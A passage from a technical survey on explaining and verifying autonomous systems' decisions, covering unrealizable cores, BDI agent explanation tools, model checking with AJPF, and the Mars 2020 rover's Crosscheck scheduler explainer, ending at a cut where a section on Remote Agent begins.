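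Two later papers extend the analysis. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) defines causes by comparing the actual run with the most similar runs in which the supposed cause is absent. The result depends on the measure of similarity, and counting the variables that differ gives a test close to the but-for test. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (2024) uses a logic that can express time limits. Explaining the missing dust devil film would need a similar logic, because the cause was a drive that ended 22 minutes late.

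### Explaining why a task is impossible

Sometimes the alternative an operator asks about was impossible. The program by Kasenberg and colleagues then reports this but does not look for the reason. *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, by Raman and Kress-Gazit, describes software that looks for such reasons before the robot sets out. It tries to generate a controller directly from a specification in restricted English and, if none exists, highlights the sentences responsible.

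A task is unsatisfiable if no run could complete it, such as visiting the porch without ever entering it. A task is merely unrealizable if some runs would complete it but the environment can prevent the robot from doing so. For example, a robot told to patrol a house where somebody may close a door fails only if the door closes.

Raman and Kress-Gazit illustrate an unrealizable task with a robot that plays hide-and-seek. The robot counts while the other player hides, and starts seeking when it hears a whistle. After it finds the player, it hides, and after the player finds it, it counts again. It must also never count and hide at the same time.

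No controller can satisfy these rules, even though they look sensible. The specification allows the robot's sensor to report that it has found the player while the robot is still counting. The robot would then have to start hiding at the next step. Only the whistle can end the counting, so the robot would have to count and hide at once. An engineer could exclude this case by adding the assumption that the robot never finds the player while counting.

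The sensor report in this example is part of a counterstrategy, a plan by which the environment can always force the robot to fail. The software lets the user play the robot's part against the counterstrategy and see step by step why every move loses. Counterstrategies for larger tasks are difficult to read. *A Symbolic Justice Violations Transition System for Unrealizable GR(1) Specifications* reports that they often contain thousands of states, and proposes a much smaller version with notes on how the environment forces each failure.

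A shorter explanation gives only the rules that conflict. In *Towards Minimal Explanations of Unsynthesizability for High-Level Robot Behaviors*, Raman and Kress-Gazit find such a set, called an unrealizable core, by removing one rule at a time. Suppose a rover has the conflicting rules about batteries and storms, plus one about its camera:

- R1: never drive with a low battery.
- R2: drive to shelter whenever a storm approaches.
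- R3: heat the camera before every film.

The program first removes R3. The remaining rules are still unrealizable, so R3 is not part of the problem and stays out. Removing R2 makes the remaining rules realizable, so the program puts R2 back. The same happens with R1. The core is therefore R1 and R2. It is a minimal conflict set, meaning that its rules cannot all be met together, but the rest can be met if any one is removed. The Mars rover's scheduling tools use a related idea for activities that do not fit into a plan.

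The input is a specification, which includes assumptions about the environment, and often a map. One of Raman and Kress-Gazit's examples is a hospital robot that starts in a closet and must carry meals from the kitchen to all patient rooms without entering any public room. Whether it can do so depends on the floor plan. No trace is needed, because the question is about every possible run.

The program needs one test for each rule, but each test may be slow. For full LTL, the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, so many tools accept only GR(1), a fragment of LTL that allows faster synthesis. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* reports that earlier methods were slow even for GR(1) and found only one core. It presents a faster algorithm and another that finds every core. Finding every core matters because a specification may contain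 several independent conflicts, and an engineer who repairs only one will still have no controller.

A core faithfully explains why the software could not produce a controller, provided that it is computed from the same specification and map the software used. It does not indicate which rule to give up. A user who is not an engineer may also find a sentence in ordinary English more helpful than a highlighted rule. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, by Raman, Lignos and colleagues, describes a system that takes commands in natural language and gives feedback on the ones a robot cannot carry out.

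Conflicting constraints can also explain a run that has already surprised someone. *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) considers a wind park that commands a turbine into normal operation but observes it adjusting its blades instead. The park has a simple three-state model of the turbine, while the turbine has a detailed model of itself. A solver combines the two models with the park's command, the turbine's assumptions about its surroundings, and the requirement that both models agree on the outcome.

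If the solver finds no run that satisfies all the constraints, the turbine's behaviour does not match the park's expectation. The program then takes a set of conflicting constraints, removes the turbine's assumption with the highest weight, and repeats this until the remaining constraints are consistent. The removed assumptions are the explanation. In this example, the explanation is the assumption that the wind speed is above the turbine's limit.

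The weights affect which explanation the program gives. In a second case study, a traffic controller orders a car to proceed, but the car stops. The conflicting constraints are the order, the expectation that cars obey it, the presence of a pedestrian, and the rule that cars stop for pedestrians. Removing either the pedestrian or the rule would resolve the conflict, so the weights determine which one the controller is told about. The program returns only one explanation even when several would restore consistency, and that explanation is only as faithful as the turbine's or car's model of itself.

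Solving took 0.22 seconds for a turbine model with 10 states and runs of up to 7 steps, but 72 seconds for one with 31 states and runs of up to 28 steps. Adding cars increased the time much less, from 0.07 seconds for one car to 0.6 seconds for ten. Alkhiyami and colleagues conclude that solving these problems in real time is infeasible, and plan to store explanations in advance for situations that engineers expect. That could suit a spacecraft with a slow processor, but it would leave out unexpected situations, which often most need explaining.

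### Inferring a rule from behaviour

Replay, causal analysis and conflict sets all need a written rule, and there may not be one for an unforeseen fault. Deng, Eshima and colleagues (2023) address this problem for life support, the equipment that keeps a crew's air and water safe, in *Causal Signal Temporal Logic for the Environmental Control and Life Support System*. They are concerned that people still have to troubleshoot unanticipated anomalies themselves, and that crews in future deep space habitats will too.

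Programs that infer STL formulas usually start from recordings of normal and faulty behaviour. They fill in a template by searching for thresholds and time limits that separate the two groups. For a ventilation fault, the result might be:

F[0,60] G[0,10] airflow < 40

The formula means that at some point within an hour, the airflow falls below 40 percent and stays there for ten minutes. If it is true of every faulty recording and no normal one, the crew has a short description of the fault that they can check against their instruments.

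A formula that separates the recordings may not identify the cause. If a failing fan reduces the airflow and lets a compartment heat up, a formula about temperature may separate the recordings as well as one about airflow. A crew that relied on the temperature formula might cool the compartment and leave the fan broken. This is the reason for adding causal analysis to STL.

Baharisangari, Ruan and colleagues published one such method in 2025, for causes whose effect depends on how strong they are and how long they last. For example, a fan that runs slowly for a minute may do no harm, but an hour could be dangerous. The method finds statistically meaningful time intervals, infers STL formulas for them, and uses transfer entropy to draw a diagram of causes. Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one signal helps to predict another, beyond what can be predicted from the second signal's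 own past. Because it measures only prediction, an unrecorded third signal that drives both could create a false link.

Expert knowledge can rule out some false links. In *Data Driven Real Timed Failure Propagation Graph Refinement for Complex System Fault Diagnosis*, an expert draws part of a graph showing how faults spread, and an algorithm then adds to it using labelled recordings. The researchers tested this on equipment that emulates a spacecraft's power system.

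Inference can be slow because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, and the program has to check each candidate against the recordings. Templates keep the search manageable, but the program can then find only rules in the forms its designers thought of.

Inferred formulas are also the least likely to be faithful explanations of a decision. In the rover's log, the battery runs low and the storm arrives at the same step, so the log fits "never drive with a low battery", "never drive in a storm" and "never drive for more than two steps". No algorithm can determine from this log alone which rule the software follows, if it follows any of them. Engineers could find out more by running the software in a simulator with a full battery and a storm, and then with a low battery and clear skies.

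## How can an agent with explicit beliefs and goals report its reasons?

An operator who wants to know whether the low battery or the storm stopped the rover needs a record of how the software decided. BDI agents can supply one because they look up their stored beliefs, goals and plans whenever they make a choice. A belief here is a statement that the program currently treats as true.

### What the agent records

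Gwendolen is a programming language for BDI agents. Its programs consist mainly of plans, each with an event that triggers it, a guard (a condition that must hold for the plan to apply) and a list of steps. A rover with the goal of patrolling, written +!patrol, might have three plans:

- P1: +!patrol : {low_battery} ← stop
- P2: +!patrol : {storm} ← stop
- P3: +!patrol : {true} ← drive

The agent repeats a short cycle. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, changed the software that runs Gwendolen programs so that it logs what happens during the cycle. The table shows the cycle for the rover, starting with perception. A task here is a goal or event that the agent is currently dealing with, which BDI researchers call an intention.

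| Stage | What the agent does | What the log records | Rover example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Compares sensor reports with its beliefs and queues any changes | A new task that came from a percept (a sensor report) | Queue low_battery and storm |
| Pick a task | Chooses one of its current tasks | The task and its number | Task 1, patrol |
| Find plans | Tests the guards of the plans for that task | Every guard that held | P1, P2 and P3 apply |
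| Select a plan | Takes the first that applies, by default | The selected plan | P1 |
| Carry out a step | Acts, or adds or removes a belief or goal | The action or change, and its task | stop |

Adding a belief is a one-step task, and the table is based on the assumption that the rover adds both beliefs before it returns to patrolling.

The log entries are faithful because the software writes them while it makes the choice, using the guards and beliefs that determine it. Here they show that the guards of both P1 and P2 held and that the agent selected P1. The operator can see that the low battery stopped the rover and that the storm would have stopped it otherwise. Copying the agent's whole state at every step would slow the agent down, so the log keeps only key events, from which a program can reconstruct the rest.

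### Answering "why" and "why not"

*Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) had already defined how to turn such a log into answers to "why" questions for AgentSpeak, a related language. The reason for an action is an earlier point at which a different choice would have prevented it. There are usually many such points, so the answer gives the nearest one, and the programmer can ask "why" again. The chain of answers ends at the goal the programmer gave the agent at the start.

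Under these definitions, an agent took step S of a plan because:

1. the event that triggers the plan occurred,
2. the plan's guard was true at that moment,
3. every plan earlier in the list had a false guard or had already failed, and
4. every step before S in the plan succeeded.

P1 is the rover's first plan and "stop" is its first step, so only the first two conditions matter. The rover stopped because it had the goal of patrolling and believed its battery was low.

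If the programmer asks why the agent did not take step S, there are three possible answers:

- The guard of the plan containing S was false.
- The agent started that plan, but it failed before reaching S.
- An earlier plan succeeded, so the agent never tried that one.

Suppose the operator asks why the rover did not drive. The guard of P3 is always true, so the answer is that an earlier plan, P1, succeeded. That answer leaves out the storm, even though the log contains it. If the programmer had written the guard of P3 as "battery not low and no storm", the rover would behave the same way, but the answer would be that this guard was false, and the operator would see both conditions. Programmers who want useful explanations therefore need to plan for them when they write the guards and other parts of the plans.

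In Winikoff's example, an agent must deliver a red, a yellow and a blue block, in that order. It delivers the first two and picks up a blue block, but then goes to fetch another blue block and fails to lift it. When the programmer asks why it tried to fetch the other block, the program returns the guard of the fetching plan: the block is blue, blue is the next colour, and the agent is not holding that block. The programmer asks a further question, learns that the last condition has been true since the start, and realises that the guard should have required the agent not to be holding any block. A justification such as "the agent needed a blue block" would have hidden the mistake.

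Winikoff did not test the prototype with users. The best evidence that such tools help comes from the Whyline, a similar tool for ordinary programs, which cut debugging time by a factor of eight in one evaluation.

Koeman and colleagues adapted the approach for people who use robots but do not program them. Their version leaves out the fourth condition because, they argue, users would not normally consider it part of an explanation. It also stops at the reason for selecting the plan, but users can keep clicking to follow the chain until it ends at a percept or the start of the program. The programmer supplies a dictionary that translates code such as enactRoute(route2, t2) into "enact route2 with target t2".

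They tried the button on an agent that guides an uncrewed aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. The agent's developers said the explanations would be useful to expert operators, but this feedback was informal. The button also cannot answer "why not" questions.

A full answer can still contain more than the user wants. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shortens it by using the foil, the alternative the user asks about. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts remain: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it. A study with human participants found some evidence that people preferred the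 contrastive answers, but no clear benefit from giving an explanation at all.

Robots also repeat actions, so an answer has to refer to a particular occasion. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) therefore attaches a time to every reason. Its example is a cleaning robot that checks one location after another. When asked why the robot picked up garbage at time 2, the prototype reports that the robot believed there was no garbage at time 1 but some at time 2. It also lists the goals the robot was pursuing and the plan it rejected because garbage was present.

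The explainer is a separate program that works from the agent's trace. In principle, an operator could run it on Earth using a trace sent back by a rover. However, the team translated the cleaning robot's trace by hand because they had not finished the conversion software. The method also requires each action to appear in only one plan, so a programmer would have to give the rover's two "stop" actions different names. If the trace lacks information about an action's conditions or effects, the answer is less detailed but, the team argues, not wrong.

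### Finding where agent and user disagree

A user surprised by a robot may not know which question to ask. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) presents a method in which the agent and the user compare their views until they find a difference.

In the main example, a rover has to drive to a waypoint, then to a second location, and drill there. It stops at the waypoint, and the user asks why it did not make the second drive at step 17. The rover asks why the user expected it to. The user names the plan and the three beliefs that should have triggered it: the rover was at the waypoint, it had the goal of reaching the second location, and the terrain was safe. The rover agrees with the first two but reports that at step 15 it stopped believing the terrain was safe. The user asks why, the rover answers that it perceived the change, and the dialogue ends.

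In another example, the user and the robot know the same plans but rank them differently. The user expects the robot to inspect a wall, but the robot gives priority to inspecting barrels.

Dennis and Oren prove that every dialogue ends. They also prove that if the two parties disagree about which action the agent should have taken, some dialogue will lead to the source of the disagreement. The source is a plan that only one of them knows, a difference in priorities, or a difference in what they perceived. The maximum number of exchanges grows in proportion to the number of plans, the number of conditions in each guard and the number of time steps.

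These proofs assume that both parties apply the plans correctly to what they believe, which people often fail to do. In the implementation, a second program played the user. Signal delay would also make a live dialogue with a Mars rover very slow, so an operator would have to use a copy of the agent's program and trace on Earth instead.

### Checking the program that will run

Each of these explanations concerns a single run. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker that can establish what a Gwendolen agent will do in every run. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that AJPF examines runs of the actual program, whereas most model checkers examine a separate model of the system. Gwendolen programs run on a Java virtual machine, the software that executes Java code. AJPF uses a special version that can return to each point where the program could have gone another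 way and try the other options. If a run breaks the specification, AJPF returns it as a counterexample. Engineers use AJPF before deployment, so it does not slow the agent down.

Specifications for AJPF use LTL with extra operators, including B for what the agent believes, I for what it intends and A for what it does. The battery rule becomes:

G(B low_battery → ¬A drive)

The agent tests a guard only when it selects a plan. Suppose P3 had two "drive" steps instead of one. If the battery ran low after the first, the agent could add the belief and still carry out the second. AJPF would find this run and return it.

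AJPF cannot search the real environment, so a small program replaces it and gives the agent every combination of percepts. Two yes-or-no percepts have four combinations in each cycle, and ten have 1,024. The search can become very large, and *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) reports that AJPF explores the whole state space for each property. The search is feasible mainly because agents reason about statements such as low_battery rather than exact sensor readings.

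A proof about the agent's beliefs is not a proof about the world. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, give the example of a robot that searches for survivors after a disaster:

G(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

This means that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The property can hold even if a survivor lies under rubble where the sensors cannot detect them. To prove that the area really is empty, engineers have to assume that the sensors detect every survivor, and they need other evidence for that assumption.

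The same researchers could not prove that a satellite always stays on its path, because a broken fuel line, for example, can push it off. They could prove that whenever the satellite believes it has left the path, it eventually intends to return. One failed proof also revealed that a satellite could try to move to two places at once if it received a new destination while correcting its path.

An agent can satisfy a verified property about its beliefs even when those beliefs are false. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) had a simulated Curiosity rover patrol three waypoints, skip any with high radiation, and keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind. They used AJPF to verify that whenever the rover sets off for a waypoint, it eventually believes it is there. If the rover estimated its position by counting wheel turns and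 its wheels spun in sand, it could believe it had reached the waypoint without having moved.

The team used other tools for what AJPF could not check. They used Dafny, a program verifier, to prove for a simplified model that the software classes conditions as "fine" when wind speed and radiation are both below 5. They used another model checker to verify the messages between the software and the arm, mast and wheels. Runtime monitors then checked whether simulator readings matched the assumptions of the Dafny model. The team left linking these results to future work. They also assumed a known map and enough battery power.

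### A rover in a nuclear waste store

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that could answer questions about both past and future behaviour. Its example is a rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste in steel drums. The rover measures radiation at each waypoint, keeps a set distance from the drums and avoids areas of high radiation if it can. All information passes through, or is copied to, a central unit made up of a BDI agent and an explainer.

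Suppose the rover is driving from Waypoint A to Waypoint B when it detects an obstacle and goes to Waypoint C instead. The operator asks why it went to C rather than B. The explainer has stored the sensor data, the belief that there is an obstacle, and the change of plan that the belief triggered. It uses these records to answer that the sensors show an obstacle between A and B and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. It can also attach a picture of the obstacle so that the operator can check.

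A nuclear inspector might instead ask, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?", where X is too close to a drum. The rover has never tried to go there, so there is no log entry to cite. The explainer has to carry out a dry run, in which the agent reasons about an instruction without acting on it:

1. The explainer sends the agent the instruction to go to X.
2. The agent finds the plan for that instruction and tests whether it can carry it out.
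3. The test fails because, according to the agent's map, X is closer to a drum than the rules allow.
4. The explainer reports this reason to the inspector.

An ordinary BDI agent would need changes to do this, because the explainer must be able to start the agent's reasoning and find out what blocked the plan. Luckcuck and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent simulated its own reasoning to assess the ethical consequences of its actions.

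A dry run shows the inspector only that the agent would refuse one instruction given its present beliefs. With a different map, or while avoiding an obstacle, the agent might still choose to go to X. To rule this out, engineers would need to check the agent with AJPF under every combination of percepts.

The architecture is an untested design. Luckcuck and colleagues wrote the paper in 2022, posted it in 2026, and left implementation to future work. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes a related implementation, a Gwendolen agent for a robot in a nuclear waste store. The researchers used AJPF to verify the agent's decisions, which provides guarantees about the agent but does not answer an operator's questions.

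### Should high-level decisions stay symbolic?

All these methods need an agent that makes decisions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Fisher and colleagues argue that engineers should build autonomous systems around such an agent and leave continuous control to other software. In an uncrewed aircraft, for example, the agent chooses the destination and the autopilot flies there. The agent steps in again only if something unexpected happens or a new decision is needed.

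An agent with explicit beliefs and goals makes its important choices in one place, where engineers can inspect and verify them. A neural network's reasons for its decisions are often opaque. Engineers can also distinguish deliberate from accidental danger. They can try to prove that the agent never intends anything it believes will lead to harm. If harm occurs anyway, the cause must be something the agent did not know. Fisher and colleagues compare this with aircraft certification, which usually assumes that a pilot will try to fly safely. Engineers can check whether an agent meets that assumption.

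The hardest decisions often come before the agent's reasoning starts. Once the waste store rover believes there is an obstacle ahead, choosing to go around it is easy, but deciding whether a dark patch in a camera image is an obstacle or a shadow is difficult. Luckcuck and colleagues would allow a neural network to make that decision. Koeman's chain of reasons and Dennis and Oren's dialogue both trace a decision back only as far as the percept, so neither can explain why the network reported an obstacle.

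Fisher and colleagues reply that whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs is a separate question from whether those beliefs are accurate. Their method addresses only the first question, and they accept that the second may need more complex techniques that can handle continuous and uncertain quantities.

This is a good reason to keep the agent symbolic, but it does not make the second question easier. If the rover took a detour because its image classifier mistook a shadow for an obstacle, its explanation would be faithful even though the obstacle did not exist. Engineers might spot the error in the attached picture, and would then know to examine the classifier rather than the plans. To find out why the classifier made the mistake, they would need methods for explaining neural networks.

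## How does the Mars rover's scheduler explain an activity that it left out?

Perseverance's scheduler calculates when each activity could run, and it often leaves one out because of when it has already scheduled the others. It has no guards, so it can't explain a decision the way a BDI agent can, by citing the guard that held when it chose a plan.

JPL built a tool called Crosscheck to find out why the scheduler left out an activity. It runs on Earth alongside Copilot, a scheduler with the same core algorithm as the rover's On Board Planner. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien describe both in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*.

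### How the scheduler places activities

The scheduler handles activities one at a time in order of priority, and never moves or removes an activity it has already placed in the same run. Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, calls the algorithm greedy because it finds a good spot for one activity and goes on to the next without looking ahead or backtracking. Backtracking would take too long on the rover, where the scheduler gets only part of a processor and runs several thousand times slower than it would on a typical laptop. Copilot would have time to backtrack, but JPL gave it the same algorithm so that planners would learn what to expect from the rover.

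Placing an activity takes two phases:

1. For each constraint, the scheduler works out the valid intervals, which are the periods when the constraint holds for the activity's whole duration. The constraints cover matters such as permitted start times, dependencies on other activities, shared equipment and relay passes. If the constraints have no valid interval in common, the activity fails.
2. Within the intervals that remain, the scheduler looks for a start time at which the rover can also be awake, heat the necessary equipment and stay within its power and battery limits. If there is none, the activity fails.

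A greedy scheduler can leave out an activity that would have fitted. Suppose two one-hour activities need the same camera. The first has higher priority and can run at any time between 10:00 and 12:00, while the second must run between 10:00 and 11:00. The scheduler puts the first at 10:00 and leaves out the second, although both would fit if the first started at 11:00. It would be faithful to explain that the camera was in use, but false to say that the two activities could not both fit.

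Experienced operators may expect the scheduler to be cleverer than it is. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that people can be surprised by how "dumb" the system is. They recommend training operators to expect that, nine times out of ten, an activity will start as early as its constraints allow, even if a later start would save energy.

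### Finding the step at which the activity stops fitting

Crosscheck first looks for the earliest point in the priority order at which the scheduler would have left the activity out. It does this by giving the scheduler only some of the higher-priority activities, followed by the one it left out.

Suppose a film comes eighth in the order and the scheduler leaves it out. Crosscheck could try it at step 1, with no other activities, then at step 2, after one other activity, and so on. Binary search is faster because each trial rules out about half of the remaining steps. In this example, the fourth activity blocks the film.

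| Trial | Activities placed before the film | Does the film fit? | Possible first failure steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Yes | 5 to 8 |
| 2 | 5 | No | 5 or 6 |
| 3 | 4 | No | 5 |

The film first fails at step 5, so Crosscheck identifies the fourth activity as directly conflicting with it. A plan with a hundred activities would need only about seven trials. A planner can then change the constraints of the conflicting activity, the failed one, or an earlier activity that affects where the conflicting one goes (Yelamanchili, Agrawal et al., 2020, *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover*).

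Binary search works only if an activity that fails at one step also fails at every later step. This is largely true here because the scheduler never moves an activity it has already placed. Adding a fifth activity, for example, leaves the first four unchanged, so it can only use up more time, equipment and energy.

Activities that enable others are an exception. If the film requires the drill to be stowed, and the sixth activity stows it, the film would fail after three activities but might fit after six. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the trial includes every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it. If either of two activities could stow the drill, Crosscheck applies the requirement only once the trial includes both, because the first might not be scheduled. Similarly, if the film depends on one particular activity, Crosscheck applies that constraint only in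 trials that include that activity. As a result, adding activities to a trial can add constraints on the film but can't help satisfy one that Crosscheck has already applied.

Heating could still break the assumption. Gaines explains that the planner can merge the heating for several activities instead of warming the same equipment separately for each one. Suppose the film needs a warm camera mast, but the heater is not allowed to start late enough to warm it for the film alone. The fifth activity warms the mast, so the film can share that heat, but the seventh activity takes the only time left for the film. The film would not fit at steps 1 to 5, would fit at steps 6 and 7, and would not fit at step 8.

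Binary search would test steps 4, 2 and 1. The film would fail each time, so the search would report that it fails by itself because of the heater. A planner who solved the heating problem would find the film still missing, because the seventh activity blocked it in the full plan. Working backwards from step 8 would avoid this mistake, but it generally takes more trials. The Crosscheck paper does not discuss this case, so it is unclear whether it occurs in real plans.

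### Finding the constraints that conflict

Once Crosscheck has the failure step, it looks for the smallest group of constraints that the activity could not satisfy at that step. It tests each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops at the first size that produces a conflict. Because all smaller groups are compatible, any group it finds is a minimal conflict set.

Suppose a 60-minute activity must start and finish between 10:00 and 13:00. It needs the rover's arm, which is free from 12:30 to 16:00, and a data link, which is open from 09:00 to 11:30 and from 12:00 to 15:00.

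| Constraints tested | When they all hold | Is there room for 60 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 10:00–13:00 | Yes |
| Arm | 12:30–16:00 | Yes |
| Data link | 09:00–11:30, 12:00–15:00 | Yes |
| Window and arm | 12:30–13:00 | **No** |
| Window and data link | 10:00–11:30, 12:00–13:00 | Yes |
| Arm and data link | 12:30–15:00 | Yes |

The window and the time when the arm is available overlap for only 30 minutes, so these two constraints form the conflict set. If the planner extends the window to 13:30, the activity can run from 12:30 to 13:30, when the data link is also open.

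Three constraints can also conflict even when every pair is compatible, but only if at least one of them has a gap, as the data link does. Crosscheck would then test groups of three. The paper's pseudocode repeats the loop while it has found a conflict, which seems to be a misprint, since the text describes a search that continues until it finds one.

In the worst case, only the full set of constraints conflicts, and Crosscheck has to test every smaller group first. With n constraints there are 2^n groups, and testing each one takes up to n intersections. The running time is therefore O(n·2^n), which more than doubles with each added constraint.

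This is tolerable because n is small. Crosscheck first combines all constraints of the same type, and the paper lists seven types. When n is 7, n·2^n is only 896. In realistic plans, the largest conflict set had three members. The search also runs on ordinary computers on Earth, where it takes up little of Crosscheck's total running time. According to the paper, an existing algorithm, QuickXplain, scales better.

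Removing one constraint at a time, as Raman and Kress-Gazit do with a robot's rules, would need only seven tests but would find just one set of conflicting constraints. Crosscheck reports every conflict of the smallest size. In one example from Yelamanchili and colleagues, an activity had to run in parallel with another that used the same equipment, and its time window didn't allow it to run then either. Crosscheck reported both conflicts, so the planner could fix them together. A separate conflict between three constraints would appear only after the planner had fixed both and rerun the scheduler.

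### Deciding what to change

A conflict set does not show which constraint is easiest to relax. In another example, an activity's time window clashes with a relay pass. Science planners can't realistically move the pass, so they would change the window. In a third example, the drill must be stowed and no earlier activity stows it, so the planner has to add one that does.

Crosscheck identifies the constraints to change but does not calculate new values for them. In the worked example, the planner would have to work out from the displayed intervals that the window must extend to 13:30. The paper leaves explicit suggestions to future work.

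Failures in the second phase are harder to attribute to one constraint. The scheduler may reject one start time because of peak power and another because the battery would run too low, and Crosscheck lists all such reasons. For a battery problem, it also ranks the earlier activities by the energy they used. In the paper's example, preheating the wheels and the arm accounts for more than 90 percent of the energy listed, so the planner might move one of the activities that need this heating. But the ranking can mislead because it includes activities from before the battery was last full, which cannot have caused the shortage.

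### How the mission uses Crosscheck

Before the landing, science planners tried the tool in weekly sessions, building plans and diagnosing failures. The developers report that the feedback was positive and that users could usually tell from the failure note alone what to change. Some users did not know terms such as "valid interval", and they needed to understand the priority order to make sense of everything on the screen. The paper gives no count of correct and incorrect diagnoses.

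The rover team began using Crosscheck in operations soon after the February 2021 landing, according to *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021). The tool remained in use after the On Board Planner took over in October 2023. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to catch failures before a plan leaves Earth, and Hazelrig and colleagues list it among the mission's planning software. Neither talk reports how often planners use it or how often its explanations lead to a successful repair.

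At this stage, Crosscheck explains a prediction, which Copilot bases on expected durations, temperatures and battery charge. But *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the rover revises its schedule an average of 16 times a day. For the missing dust devil film, Copilot would have expected the drive to end at 13:30 and scheduled the film, so Crosscheck would have had no failure to explain.

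If planners reran the schedule with the drive's actual end time, the same method would report that the film's time window conflicts with the requirement to wait for the drive. The 2020 paper anticipated this use, but Connell and colleagues describe separate tools for working out what happened on board.

### Arguing for and against a satellite's schedule

Crosscheck must be able to rerun the scheduler and inspect its constraints. Some researchers instead build explanations outside the scheduler using argumentation, which represents a decision as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling (Full Paper with Proofs)* (Čyras, Letsios and colleagues, 2018) uses attacks between assignments to explain why a schedule is infeasible or inefficient.

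*Explaining AI Decisions in Autonomous Satellite Scheduling via Computational Argumentation* (Powell and Riccardi, 2024) applied the idea to an Earth observation satellite. A learned component decides at each moment whether the satellite should photograph one of ten targets, process an image, send one to the ground or stay idle. The method gives each possible action points for conditions that support it and subtracts points for conditions or other actions that count against it. The table shows the rounded scores when the satellite sent down its image of target 4 rather than its image of target 7.

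| Argument | Target 4 (chosen) | Target 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Available power | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mission goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Processed image in memory | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ground station in range | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probability from the learned component | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Attacks from other transmissions | −0.03 | −0.97 |
| Attacks from other kinds of action | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| Total | 4.01 | 2.12 |

Powell and Riccardi conclude that the choice was justifiable. But both images score the same on physical conditions and the mission goal. Their scores differ only in the probability and in the attacks by other transmissions, which the method also derives from the learned component's probabilities. The satellite therefore sent image 4 because the learned component strongly preferred it, and the scores do not explain that preference.

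The result also depends on the chosen weights. The method is supposed to subtract 5 points if a target is out of sight, which should rule out photographing it. In one published calculation the penalty is only 1, so an impossible photograph scores 1.49 instead of about −2.51. Each moment in the schedule requires more than 3,500 calculations, and Powell and Riccardi say the method's scalability still needs testing.

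Their later work uses language models to make explanations easier to request and read. Powell and Riccardi (2025), in *Generating textual explanations for scheduling systems*, asked GPT-4 and LLaMA about schedules that assign jobs to machines. Overall accuracy was 59 percent for GPT-4 and 35 percent for LLaMA, though both models are now old. In *Question answering over knowledge graphs for explainable satellite scheduling* (2025), a language model writes code that retrieves facts from a structured database of the schedule, so the answer is based on recorded data. *TRACE-cs* (2024), which concerns university course schedules, goes further and uses logic to compute the explanation. The language model translates the user's question into logical form and puts the explanation into ordinary language.

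Khan (2026), in *Why Not?*, tested what can go wrong when an explanation does not come from the scheduler's own constraints. For three radar satellites and ten imaging requests, seven of them impossible, Khan compared explanations derived from the constraints with those of a simple program. The program inspected the finished schedule and reported what blocked the most promising opportunity for each request.

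For two of the seven requests, the simple program reported a missing ground contact, although full storage alone was enough to block them. An operator might have paid for an extra contact and still not received the image. A missing ground contact blocked three other requests on one type of satellite, and full storage blocked them on the other. The simple program reported only the missing contact for all three. This was a single constructed example, and the program was Khan's stand-in for existing methods, not Powell and Riccardi's software.

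Khan's own method forces the rejected request into the schedule. If no schedule can then satisfy every constraint, it removes constraints one at a time until a minimal conflict set remains. If such a schedule exists, it reports which other requests would be displaced and how much value the mission would lose. Khan also describes how to find the smallest change that would make a request possible, such as accepting 28 percent cloud cover instead of 20 percent, but did not fully test this. Finding a conflict set took 0.18 seconds per request with 25 requests and 11.3 seconds with 200.

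This approach suits a scheduler that searches for the best overall schedule, but it could give the wrong reason when Perseverance's greedy scheduler omits an activity. In the example of the two camera activities, forcing the second into the plan would show that both fit and that nothing would be lost by including it. The scheduler left out the second activity because it had already placed the first at 10:00 and would not move it. Crosscheck can find this reason because it reruns the greedy algorithm.

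## What have flown missions done to make autonomous software trustworthy?

Crosscheck can show planners why Perseverance's scheduler would leave out an activity. But before JPL let the scheduler run the rover with nobody watching, it also needed evidence that the software would not drain the battery or miss a relay pass. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) reviews how engineers on earlier missions dealt with the same problem and divides their methods into testing, formal methods and "informal methods", such as design reviews, code reviews and coding rules.

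### Remote Agent

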